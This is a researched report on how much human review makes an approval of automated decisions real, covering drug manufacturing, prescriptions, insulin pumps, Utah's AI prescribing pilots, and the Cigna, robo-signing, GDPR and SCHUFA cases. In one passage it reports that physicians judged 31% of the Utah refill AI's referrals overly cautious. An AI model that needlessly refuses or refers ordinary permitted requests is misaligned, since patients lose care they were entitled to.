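Both annexes are guidance on interpreting binding EU manufacturing rules. The Qualified Person's duty comes from a 2001 directive, which a new one will replace. According to RAPS's *EU’s new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026), the new legislation takes effect on December 23, 2026. The reform keeps the role, and the ECA Academy's *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation* reports that the conditions for becoming a Qualified Person have moved to an annex and are not much easier to meet.

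### The EU's draft rules on AI in drug factories

EU inspectors are also preparing an annex on AI with PIC/S, an international group of drug inspectorates. The 2025 consultation draft, *Annex 22*, covers AI models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or the reliability of data. These models must not change during use and must always give the same output for the same input. Under the draft, large language models and other generative AI "should not be used" in critical applications, but they may do less critical work if qualified staff take responsibility for ensuring that the output is suitable.

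An agent that writes master production records, as Purolea's did, might therefore be unacceptable under the draft even if a person carefully reviews its work. A manufacturer could argue that a document has no direct effect on a drug until a person approves it. The draft doesn't settle this, but the FDA's letter expressly permits agents to write such records with human review.

If a company tests an allowed model less because a person makes the final decision, the draft requires the company to describe that person's responsibility and monitor their training and consistency. The company must also keep records and may need to have someone review every output. A new model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so a company must know how well its human inspectors perform before replacing them.

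Reviewers who check every output can still miss an error that shows up only across many cases. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes an unnamed client's AI tool that rated the risk of manufacturing problems. The quality team approved each rating. At one packaging site, the tool rated every problem medium or low, including some that should have been high, because the company had trained it on data from a sterile manufacturing site and it relied on words such as "sterile". Each rating looked plausible alone, so the company discovered the error only when it compared several months of ratings by site. This is one consultant's account of one client, so it doesn't indicate how common such errors are, but it's a good reason to review approvals in groups as well as one at a time.

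Annex 22 was still a draft in early November 2026, and the final version may drop its exclusion of generative AI. *Good manufacturing practice*, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) page for a June workshop, reports that consultation responses suggested support for potentially allowing these models. The EMA asked experts whether technical safeguards can reliably catch made-up data, how much human oversight would still be necessary, and whether some critical decisions would remain unsuitable for generative AI regardless of safeguards and oversight.

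EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, give early 2027 as the expected publication date for Annex 22. The EU is also revising Annex 11, with stronger requirements for audit trails and electronic signatures. GMP Publishing's summary of the inspectors' work plan lists the last quarter of 2026 as the target for that revision. The 2011 version of Annex 11 applies until a new one takes effect.

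## Who must authorize a prescription, a hospital order or an automated dose?

The quality unit at a drug plant approves a batch of tablets without knowing who will take them, and someone else must decide whether a particular patient should. In the United States, a practitioner must sign every prescription for an opioid, but a hospital can approve some treatments in advance for a class of patients, and an insulin pump can adjust its doses all day without anyone approving each change.

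### Electronic prescriptions for controlled drugs

The DEA's rules on controlled drugs, such as opioids and some sedatives, are the strictest. They appear in the eCFR's *Electronic Prescriptions*, and they let staff prepare a prescription that only the practitioner can sign. Suppose a surgeon wants a patient to have oxycodone after an operation:

1. *Entry.* An assistant types in the patient, drug and dose.
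2. *Display.* The software shows the surgeon the date, the patient's full name, the drug, its strength and form, the quantity, the directions, and the surgeon's own name, address and DEA number. For drugs that allow refills, it also shows how many.
3. *Ready to sign.* The surgeon marks the prescription as ready. If anyone changes these details afterwards, the surgeon has to review them and mark the prescription again.
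4. *Statement.* With the details still on the screen, the software explains that the next step legally signs the prescription and sends it to the pharmacy.
5. *Signature.* The surgeon uses two of three factors: a password or similar secret, a biometric such as a fingerprint, and a separate device such as a security token.
6. *Sealing.* The software adds a digital signature and a time stamp. Any later change to the required information cancels the prescription.

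This procedure establishes who signed, what they signed and that they meant to sign it. It does less to ensure that the surgeon had enough information. The screen doesn't have to show the diagnosis, the patient's allergies or the other drugs they take. The surgeon can catch a typing error from the screen but may need the medical record to tell whether oxycodone is a good idea. The DEA leaves that judgment to the practitioner, who may prescribe controlled drugs only for a legitimate medical purpose and is responsible for mistakes in what the assistant typed.

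The rules set no minimum reading time, but they limit bulk signing. A practitioner may sign several prescriptions with one authentication only if they are all for the same patient, and must mark each one as ready to sign while its details are displayed. Prescriptions for thirty patients therefore require thirty full authentications, whereas the FDA's Part 11 allows a shortcut after the first signature.

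Within seven days of the end of each month, the software must also give practitioners a log of the controlled drugs they prescribed. Anyone who discovers a prescription they didn't sign must tell the DEA within one business day. The log could expose the use of a stolen password and token, which the checks at signing might miss.

The rules allow the practitioner's "agent" to enter data, but the Controlled Substances Act defines an agent as an authorized person, so the word doesn't cover an AI agent. Still, the rules don't expressly stop software from filling in the fields, and the practitioner would be responsible for the result. Signing is more restricted, because practitioners may not let anyone else use their credentials, and a prescription isn't valid if one of the software's required functions was switched off when they signed it.

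### Hospital orders and late signatures

Hospitals have more freedom over when a practitioner signs. Medicare's conditions of participation (*42 CFR 482.24*) require every order to be dated, timed and promptly authenticated. The ordering practitioner can authenticate it, and so can another practitioner responsible for the patient, if state law and hospital policy allow it.

Suppose a doctor telephones at 3 a.m. and orders a potassium infusion. The nurse writes down the order and starts the infusion, and the doctor signs the order at eight. The doctor authorized the treatment by telephone, and by signing only accepts the written record of it. If the nurse misheard the dose, the doctor may notice the error when signing, but too late to prevent it. A colleague who signs instead may not know what the doctor said.

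CMS used to require authentication of verbal orders within 48 hours. The Federal Register's *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Reform of Hospital and Critical Access Hospital Conditions* (2012) removed that deadline and deferred to state law. Under the guidelines labeled *A-0454*, CMS inspectors still check whether the practitioner who signed an order was caring for the patient and had authority to write it.

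CMS's inspection guidelines also cover rubber-stamped signatures and automatic authentication. A hospital may use a signature stamp if only the person named on it uses it, although Medicare may refuse to pay a claim that relies on stamped records. Automatic authentication is acceptable only if the practitioner could review the entry, so a doctor can't authenticate a dictated note before it is typed. The hospital must be able to show that the doctor authenticated the entry after it was created. If a doctor simply fails to reject an entry by a deadline, it remains unauthenticated.

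A hospital that used an AI agent to draft orders therefore couldn't treat a draft as approved just because no doctor had objected by the end of the shift.

### Standing orders

A standing order authorizes treatment before the patient arrives. A hospital might use one to let nurses record the heart rhythm of any adult with chest pain, and give aspirin if the patient isn't allergic, without waiting for a doctor. Hospitals use the term in different ways, and CMS acknowledges in its guidelines *A-0457* that the term has no standard definition.

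CMS requires the medical staff and the hospital's nursing and pharmacy leaders to approve the order before staff use it, base it on nationally recognized, evidence-based guidelines, and regularly review whether it is still useful and safe. Each time staff use the order, a responsible practitioner must also authenticate it in the patient's record. CMS told its inspectors in a letter that this paperwork shouldn't delay an emergency response.

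The hospital's leaders approve a class of treatments months before the patient gets aspirin, and the doctor signs afterward. At the bedside, the safeguard is the nurse, who decides whether this patient fits the order and may notice that the chest pain started with a fall. If software applied the criteria and started treatment by itself, the hospital could keep both approvals and still lose the nurse's check.

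### How an automated insulin system doses

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin day and night, and too much of it can kill them. An automated insulin system combines a glucose sensor under the skin, a pump and a program that controls the pump. One such program is Control-IQ, which runs on pumps made by Tandem Diabetes Care. The FDA first authorized it in December 2019. With its standard settings, it works roughly like this:

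1. The sensor measures glucose every five minutes and sends the reading to the pump.
2. The program predicts the patient's glucose level 30 minutes ahead.
3. If the prediction is between 112.5 and 160 milligrams per deciliter (mg/dL), the pump delivers background insulin at the patient's preset rate.
4. If the prediction is higher, the pump delivers more. If it is lower, the pump delivers less, and below 70 it stops.
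5. If the prediction is above 180, the program can also give a correction dose, at most once an hour.

Suppose the program predicts a glucose level of 210 mg/dL and, under the patient's settings, one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL. Reaching the program's target of 110 would take two units. The program gives 60% of that, or 1.2 units, before any allowance for insulin still working from earlier doses.

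Nobody could sensibly approve a decision every five minutes, or 288 times a day, least of all while asleep. People authorize the system at other points:

| Point | Who decides | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Before sale | The FDA | Whether the evidence supports the device's safety and effectiveness |
| Prescription | A clinician | Whether this patient should use it |
| Settings | The clinician and the patient | Background rates and how strongly insulin affects this patient |
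| Meals | The patient | How much carbohydrate to enter, and whether to start the meal dose |
| Alarms | The patient or a caregiver | What to do about low glucose or a lost sensor signal |
| Override | The patient or a caregiver | Whether to stop the pump or turn off automatic dosing |

The settings deserve the most attention because an error there affects many doses. If someone enters 25 instead of 50 for the effect of one unit, the correction in the example doubles to 2.4 units, and every later correction doubles too. A built-in maximum of six units per automatic correction wouldn't stop this error.

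An alarm can wake a patient whose glucose is falling, and the patient can then override the pump, but they can't remove insulin it has already delivered. The program's automatic suspension therefore matters as much as the override button. If the sensor signal disappears for long enough, the pump returns to the background rate that the clinician and patient chose in advance.

### When the FDA relies on a clinician's review

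Much medical software only gives advice. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes such software from FDA regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. The FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets these conditions. The agency revised it on January 6 and again on January 29.

- The software doesn't analyze medical images, or signals or patterns from tests and sensors.
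- It works with medical information of the kind that clinicians ordinarily discuss, such as symptoms and laboratory results.
- It supports a health professional's decision and doesn't replace or direct their judgment.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

An insulin program fails the first condition because it analyzes repeated glucose readings from a continuous monitor, which the FDA says form a pattern, unlike a single laboratory glucose result.

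For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends telling clinicians which information the software used, how its developers built and tested it, and how well it performed in clinical studies. The software should also flag missing or unexpected patient data. To avoid information overload, the FDA suggests putting the most relevant facts first and making more detail available on request. For example, a kidney specialist who sees a list of treatments, the guideline behind it and a note that a blood test is missing has information on which to base a disagreement with the software.

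Urgent decisions don't meet the fourth condition, because the clinician probably won't have time to review anything. For example, a program that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours is regulated as a device, while one that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can be exempt. The FDA also says that automation bias increases when people have to act fast. This bias can lead them to follow bad advice, or to do nothing because the software didn't prompt them.

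According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA's January revision moved the limit on urgent decisions from the third condition to the fourth. The law firm found the overall approach unchanged and pointed out that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision is "time critical".

Hospitals can still use software for urgent decisions, but the FDA regulates it as a device. The agency's reasoning is persuasive, because a doctor with ten seconds to accept a recommendation adds little protection, so somebody should examine the software beforehand. But the exemption for less urgent software has a weakness. It depends on whether the software is intended to allow an independent review and doesn't require evidence that clinicians carry one out, so a doctor could accept every recommendation in two seconds without changing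 the software's legal status.

### Utah's AI prescription refills

The exemption covers advice to health professionals. The FDA considers software a device if it makes recommendations to patients. In January 2026, the company Doctronic began using an AI chatbot to renew prescriptions for patients in Utah.

Patients upload selfies and photo ID, and the chatbot asks about their symptoms, other drugs and changes in their medical history (Axios, *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions*, 2026). It also checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription (Perrone, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). If there are no problems, it can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it refers the patient to a doctor. Axios' reporter tried to refill a normally eligible prescription and ended up in a video chat.

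Utah allows AI-driven prescription renewals through a "regulatory sandbox", which relaxes a rule for one company for a limited time. Mello's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic if the company keeps to its contract. The pilot started with about 190 drugs for chronic conditions, including blood thinners, psychiatric drugs and birth control. It excludes controlled drugs, new prescriptions and dose changes. The state later removed butalbital, a barbiturate used for headaches, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

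In the first phase, a physician must approve each renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. According to a summary by Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, the original plan was for this phase to cover 250 patients, after which physicians would review the next 1,000 patients' renewals after they were sent. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a stricter first phase. It now covers 250 prescriptions for each group of drugs, and the office must approve the move to the second phase, in which the AI may send renewals straight to the pharmacist.

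This is an improvement, because 250 cholesterol prescriptions wouldn't reveal much about blood thinners. But 250 is still a small number for finding rare errors. If the AI made a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 renewals, a group's 250 prescriptions would have only about a 22% chance of including one.

A licensed physician's name appears on every renewal in both phases. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says the physician approves it "either directly or through the protocol" that physicians set for the AI, so in the second phase the named physician may never see the renewal. The physician has authorized a system, much as hospital leaders approve a standing order, except that no nurse is at the bedside. A pharmacist can still refer a renewal to one of the company's physicians. The DEA's rules on controlled drugs would not allow a signature by protocol.

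### What the first results show

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the main results from the pilot's first five months, which were released in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them and asked for more information about the rest. A second physician then reviewed the disputed cases. At least one of the two physicians considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

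For every 100 renewals the AI recommended, the first physician questioned nine, and the second considered about six of those appropriate. The other three would have gone to the pharmacist if the AI had been working alone. Those three patients would not necessarily have been harmed, since a physician may ask for more information out of caution. The state's status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, covers about the first three months and says that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. It describes the risk in the reported disagreements as minor to moderate at most.

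The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor, because second physicians reviewed only the disagreements and could therefore only raise the score. Nobody seems to have rechecked the 91 accepted renewals. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and judged recommendations the AI had already made, so automation bias may have influenced them. A better test would have independent physicians decide each case before seeing the AI's recommendation. Utah's AI office has started an independent review.

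In the other 28% of cases, the AI didn't recommend renewal. Physicians found 31% of its clinical referrals overly cautious, and co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more drugs. That might save patients unnecessary appointments, but the agreement figures describe the AI before any such change, so a more permissive version would need new ones.

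Physicians also based their reviews on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a stomach ulcer, both the AI and the physician could approve a blood thinner without knowing about it. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing health record. It compares the benefits of access with the information clinicians usually have when they renew prescriptions. This comparison is fair because a busy clinic may renew a drug without reading the whole record.

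### The dispute over automatic renewals

Supporters argue that patients go without medicine because renewals are slow and expensive. Renewals make up about 80% of all medication activity, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medicine as prescribed causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting prescriptions. He said this share includes patients who can't afford the drug, but a chatbot doesn't lower the drug's price. According to the state's status report, there was no robust evidence of benefits yet, though users had praised the service's hours and its support for several languages.

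Many physicians object that a renewal is a medical decision. The American Medical Association warned that renewals "aren't routine checkboxes". The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that each refill "requires reassessment and clinical decision-making" and that patients who aren't reassessed may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Its chair, Alan Smith, told Perrone that patients' circumstances have often changed after six months.

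The board learned of the pilot only after it had started. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) confirms that 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter, dated April 20. They called on the state to suspend the program. The state didn't, but it has since formed a working group with the board. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that supports AI in medicine, told Perrone that the resistance comes mainly from health workers' economic fears. Some of it may, but the board's medical point about drugs whose risks change with the patient's health would still need an answer.

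Human renewals may be superficial too, which is the best answer to the board. A physician who renews twenty prescriptions between appointments may ask fewer questions than the chatbot. But the pilot compares the AI with its reviewers and doesn't measure outcomes for similar patients whose own doctors renew their drugs, so it can't yet show which method is safer. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, worries that human review will become "episodic rather than continuous" as such pilots advance.

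Federal approval is another open question. Doctronic's executives regard the AI as part of medical practice, which states regulate, and wouldn't tell Perrone whether they had asked the FDA for permission. In the first phase, Doctronic could argue that its AI only advises a physician, but that argument is much weaker once the AI sends renewals to pharmacists itself. The FDA said in July that it hadn't authorized any AI chatbot, but it has also indicated a hands-off approach. Utah says its agreements change only state rules and don't affect the FDA's powers.

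### From refills to new prescriptions

In October 2026, Utah approved the first pilot in which an AI writes initial prescriptions. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nolla Health will treat acne. Some patients are already receiving prescriptions, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. The signed agreement, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), runs for 12 months and states that it isn't an endorsement. Patients who suffer physical harm can still sue.

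Nolla's AI may prescribe only low-risk creams and gels, such as tretinoin. It must refuse or refer children, people who are pregnant or breastfeeding, and anyone with severe acne. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes three stages:

| Stage | Physician review | Condition for entering it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two independent physicians approve every prescription before it goes out | None beyond the signed agreement |
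| 2 | Physicians review prescriptions weekly, after they go out | At least 95% agreement with physicians and no missed exclusions across hundreds of cases |
| 3 | Physicians check at least 10% of cases monthly, and every reported harm or disagreement | Approval for long-term operation |

Doctronic's renewals would meet the 95% benchmark under the definition of agreement that gives 97%, but not under the one that gives 91%. The separate ban on missed exclusions is important because an agreement rate counts all disagreements equally, and prescribing a cream to a pregnant patient who shouldn't use it is a worse mistake than choosing the second-best gel.

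Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI. Lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and other states have introduced bills to license AI medical services, many based on a Cicero Institute template. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, accepts the idea of AI prescribing but told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch. An article from Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute, argues that any license for AI, like a physician's, would need common standards for what the holder must be able to do, and that passing a board-style exam is no longer enough.

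A federal bill, H.R. 238, would go further than Utah's pilots, which still put a licensed physician's name on every prescription. The bill would let an AI qualify as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state authorizes it and the FDA approves it, according to ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025). Representative David Schweikert introduced the bill in January 2025, and the House referred it to a committee.

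## When have courts and regulators treated a human approval as too thin to count?

In Utah's pilot programs, physicians approve an AI's decision to give a patient a drug. At US health insurers, doctors approve refusals to pay, which software often proposes. Patients have gone to court over whether these doctors' approvals were real. Similar disputes have arisen over bank employees who signed foreclosure papers, managers who dismissed drivers and lenders who follow credit scores.

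### Cigna: 1.2 seconds per denial

In 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a $350 blood test for vitamin D. The insurer Cigna refused to pay for it in a letter signed by a medical director, one of the doctors it employs to review claims. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that this director had denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

The denials came from a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Cigna keeps a list of tests and the diagnoses for which it considers each test necessary. Software compares the codes on a doctor's bill with the list. Cigna pays automatically if they match and otherwise sends the claim to a medical director. Former employees told ProPublica that the directors signed these denials in batches without opening patient files.

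According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The reviews took about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, they would have taken 25,000 hours, which is roughly 75 doctors working full time for those two months. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the system, told ProPublica that reviewing each denial manually would mean hiring many more medical directors.

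Cigna (2023) called the reporting inaccurate and described PxDx as simple software, not AI or an algorithm. In its longer public statement, Cigna said it used the system for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, after patients had received them, and paid 94% of the claims automatically. A doctor could resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code. Cigna maintained that medical directors reviewed claims whose codes didn't match.

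Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because its doctors signed the denials. Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California disagreed in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), writing that Cigna couldn't reasonably read the plan as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

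Drozd reached a similar conclusion under a California law that lets only a licensed physician or another competent health professional deny care as medically unnecessary. If the patients' allegations were true, the software had denied their claims, and doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each claim couldn't even oversee the software.

The judge had to assume at this stage the allegations were true. Cigna disputes them. In the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), it called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said directors looked at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

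Even by Cigna's account, a director could deny a claim without reading the patient's medical record. Van Terheyden's case suggests that the record matters even when a policy covers a test only for listed diagnoses, though Cigna could reasonably argue that it adds little in such cases. An independent doctor who read the record found the test medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. Few patients reach an independent review, and Cigna had estimated that only 5% would appeal a PxDx denial.

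Drozd dismissed the patients' claims for unpaid benefits because they hadn't identified plan terms that entitled them to payment. Three of the six also lost their other claims because Cigna's evidence showed that it hadn't used PxDx on their bills. The remaining patients could still ask for an injunction that changes how Cigna handles claims, so they can challenge a sham review without proving that Cigna should have paid for a particular test.

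No court has yet decided whether the reviews were real. In their August 2026 *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the parties reported that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They proposed October 29 as the date for the patients' request to represent a larger class. The court had earlier set the trial for November 30, 2027. A similar class action is under way in Connecticut.

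### Laws that require a clinician's own decision

Since the Cigna reporting, regulators and legislatures have specified in more detail what a clinician must do before an insurer denies care. The federal rules below cover Medicare Advantage, under which private insurers provide Medicare benefits.

| Rule | Applies from | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage rules (42 CFR 422.101 and 422.566) | January 2024, for the provisions on individual circumstances | The plan considers the patient's medical history, physician recommendations and clinical notes, and a suitable health professional reviews a denial before the plan issues it |
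| California SB 1120 | January 2025 | A licensed clinician decides medical necessity after considering the patient's history and circumstances; software may not deny, delay or modify care on that ground |
| Texas SB 815 | September 2025 | Automated systems may not make an adverse decision, even in part |
| Arizona HB 2175 | July 2026 | A medical director individually reviews each denial based on medical necessity and uses independent medical judgment |

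In February 2024, CMS issued guidance explaining that Medicare Advantage insurers may use software to predict, for example, how long a patient will need a nursing home, but can't end coverage based on that prediction alone. They must consider the individual patient's condition.

California's older law, the one in the Cigna case, mainly specified who could deny care. SB 1120 also specifies what that person must consider, so an insurer can't comply just by putting a physician's name on the software's decision. Arizona requires more independence by barring its medical directors from relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. A director who always accepted the software's proposal would have trouble showing compliance, even after opening every file.

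None of these rules sets a minimum review time. A minimum would be easy to check, but a doctor could meet it by leaving the file open and doing something else. A requirement to consider the patient's history is closer to what patients need, though compliance is harder to check.

ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, also generally prevents states from applying their insurance laws to plans that employers fund themselves, and most US workers with employer coverage are in such plans. Drozd let the California claims proceed partly because the state's requirement for a clinician's decision counts as insurance regulation, which ERISA permits for plans that buy insurance.

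### Robo-signing: swearing to files nobody had read

Banks had a similar problem with foreclosures around 2010. In about half of US states, a lender must go to court to take a borrower's house. Lenders usually proved the debt with an affidavit in which an employee swore to have personal knowledge of the loan. After the housing crash, mortgage companies needed enormous numbers of these affidavits, and some employees signed them without reading them, a practice that became known as robo-signing.

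Jeffrey Stephan, who led a signing team at GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed 8,000 to 10,000 documents a month, or roughly one a minute in a full-time job. In a Maine case, he had checked the amounts owed but hadn't read the rest of the affidavit or signed it in front of the notary.

The trial judge threw out the foreclosure judgment, found that the lender's side had submitted the affidavit in bad faith and ordered it to pay legal costs. Maine's highest court upheld the sanctions in 2011 and called the affidavit "a disturbing example of a reprehensible practice". The court also left in place the judge's refusal to hold the lender's side in contempt.

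A court that decides a case on an affidavit relies on the signer's knowledge instead of hearing a witness. If the signer has no knowledge of the facts, the court can't tell which affidavits are accurate. This was a problem even though most of the borrowers were probably behind on their payments, as banks had argued.

In February 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers, the companies that collect payments and handle foreclosures, agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states. Besides paying money and giving borrowers relief, they had to change how they prepared affidavits:

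- Employees could sign only from personal knowledge, after reviewing the records.
- They had to sign by hand, except where a court allowed electronic filing.
- The companies had to train the signers and couldn't pay them in ways that encouraged haste.
- An independent monitor tested compliance.

The ban on volume-based pay addressed a cause of robo-signing as well as the signatures. ProPublica reported that Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards of the PxDx cases they had cleared. Cigna says its directors have no incentive to deny claims, but a scorecard can encourage speed even if it doesn't affect pay.

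The settlement's servicing standards lasted three and a half years and have expired. Courts still require affidavits to rest on personal knowledge.

### The GDPR and the token gesture

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, addresses thin approvals in Article 22. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. Companies may automate such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result.

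A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve". EU data protection authorities wrote in guidelines revised in 2018 that human oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the software's output without influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. The guidelines aren't binding, but national authorities use them when enforcing the law.

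In 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber hadn't shown that humans played much more than a symbolic role in closing several drivers' accounts. Uber had closed the accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. It said that two members of its risk team had to agree before it closed an account, and a district court had accepted this in 2021. But Uber hadn't explained what its reviewers knew or how they had assessed the drivers' cases, so the requirement that two people agree didn't show that either had exercised judgment.

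Uber later received a much larger penalty. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the Dutch authority found that Uber had violated Article 22 and the duty to inform people about profiling. *Uber's €825 Million GDPR Fine* (Duman, 2026) described the violation as closing drivers' accounts without human review. If so, the fine is weaker evidence than the appeal ruling about how much review is enough, as is the FDA's letter to Purolea.

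### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in the judgment as OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA outlined its methods but kept the factors and their weights secret, and argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the lending decisions.

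In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. If only the bank's final step counted as a decision, the credit agency SCHUFA could escape Article 22 of the GDPR even though its score had largely determined the result. OQ, the loan applicant, would also have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because banks generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

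The court focused more on the lender's behavior than on the reviewer's effort. Even if a loan officer spends twenty minutes on each application, the score could still count as the decision if a low score almost always leads to a refusal. The court didn't say what share of cases counts as "almost all", or how much human review a bank's own decision would need to fall outside Article 22.

Lawyers have read the ruling differently. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* emphasizes that the banks were following the scores even if people took part. An analysis published by Mondaq says Article 22 doesn't apply if a person at the bank really deliberates before making the final decision. The two readings conflict when a careful loan officer agrees with nearly every low score. The ruling seems to favor the first reading for the credit bureau, but the second may still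 help the bank.

Later rulings have mostly concerned explanations. In February 2025 the court decided *CK v Dun & Bradstreet*, in which a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. It held that people are entitled to a clear explanation of how the system used their data to reach the result. NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores* points out that the court considered this explanation necessary for people to use their right to human intervention and contest a decision. The employee who intervenes needs an explanation too, because someone who sees only a low score has little basis for disagreeing with it.

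In October 2026, Germany's top civil court rejected SCHUFA's blanket claim of trade secrecy (Rijo, 2026, *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*). SCHUFA must explain how it weighs each type of data. The judges sent four cases back to an appeal court in Dresden and criticized six appeal courts for demanding too much proof from consumers. How much SCHUFA has to reveal about an individual score may depend on those rehearings.

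EU data protection authorities have chosen automated hiring decisions for their joint enforcement action in 2027, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* (December 3, 2026). An employer whose recruiters reject candidates with one click may then have to show how often those recruiters disagree with the software.

### What the AI Act asks of human overseers

The GDPR's rule applies to a decision about a person, while the EU's AI Act regulates the system that helps make it. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, which include many of those used for credit scoring, hiring, and pricing life and health insurance. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to:

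- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely.

Article 14 usually doesn't set a number of overseers, but it makes an exception for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border control.

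Most of Article 14 is about what overseers are able to do. A provider could comply by supplying a clear display, good instructions and an override button, even if a bank's staff never press it. Article 26 separately requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article requires a minimum review time or a certain number of overrides. Neither makes a decision invalid just because the overseer approved it too quickly, although a loan refusal could still violate the GDPR for that reason.

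Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and delayed its duties for high-risk systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the article applies from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to systems covered by the product laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices.

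### Comparing the tests

These cases and rules use four kinds of evidence, and none of them uses all four:

| Source | Time spent | Files opened | Power to depart | Actual departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna ruling | 1.2 seconds is too short for oversight, if true | Patients allege that doctors opened none | Not decided | Not decided |
| California SB 1120 | No minimum | The clinician must consider the patient's history | The clinician must make the decision | No minimum |
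| Robo-signing settlement | No minimum, but no pay that encourages haste | Signers must review the records | Not specified | Not specified |
| GDPR guidelines | No minimum | Reviewers should consider all relevant data | Authority and competence to change the decision | Routine acceptance without any influence counts against the company |
| SCHUFA ruling | Not considered | Not considered | Not considered | Refusal in almost all cases after a low score |
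| AI Act, Article 14 | No minimum | Overseers must be able to interpret the output | Overseers must be able to override it | No minimum |

Review time is better evidence that an approval was a sham than that it was real. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, but Stephan averaged about a minute per document and still hadn't read the affidavit. A review is suspicious when it takes less time than reading the material the decision depends on.

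A record of opened files is stronger evidence because it shows that the reviewer at least had the information on screen, though not that they read it. Similarly, an auditor can learn little about a review from a manager's sign-off.

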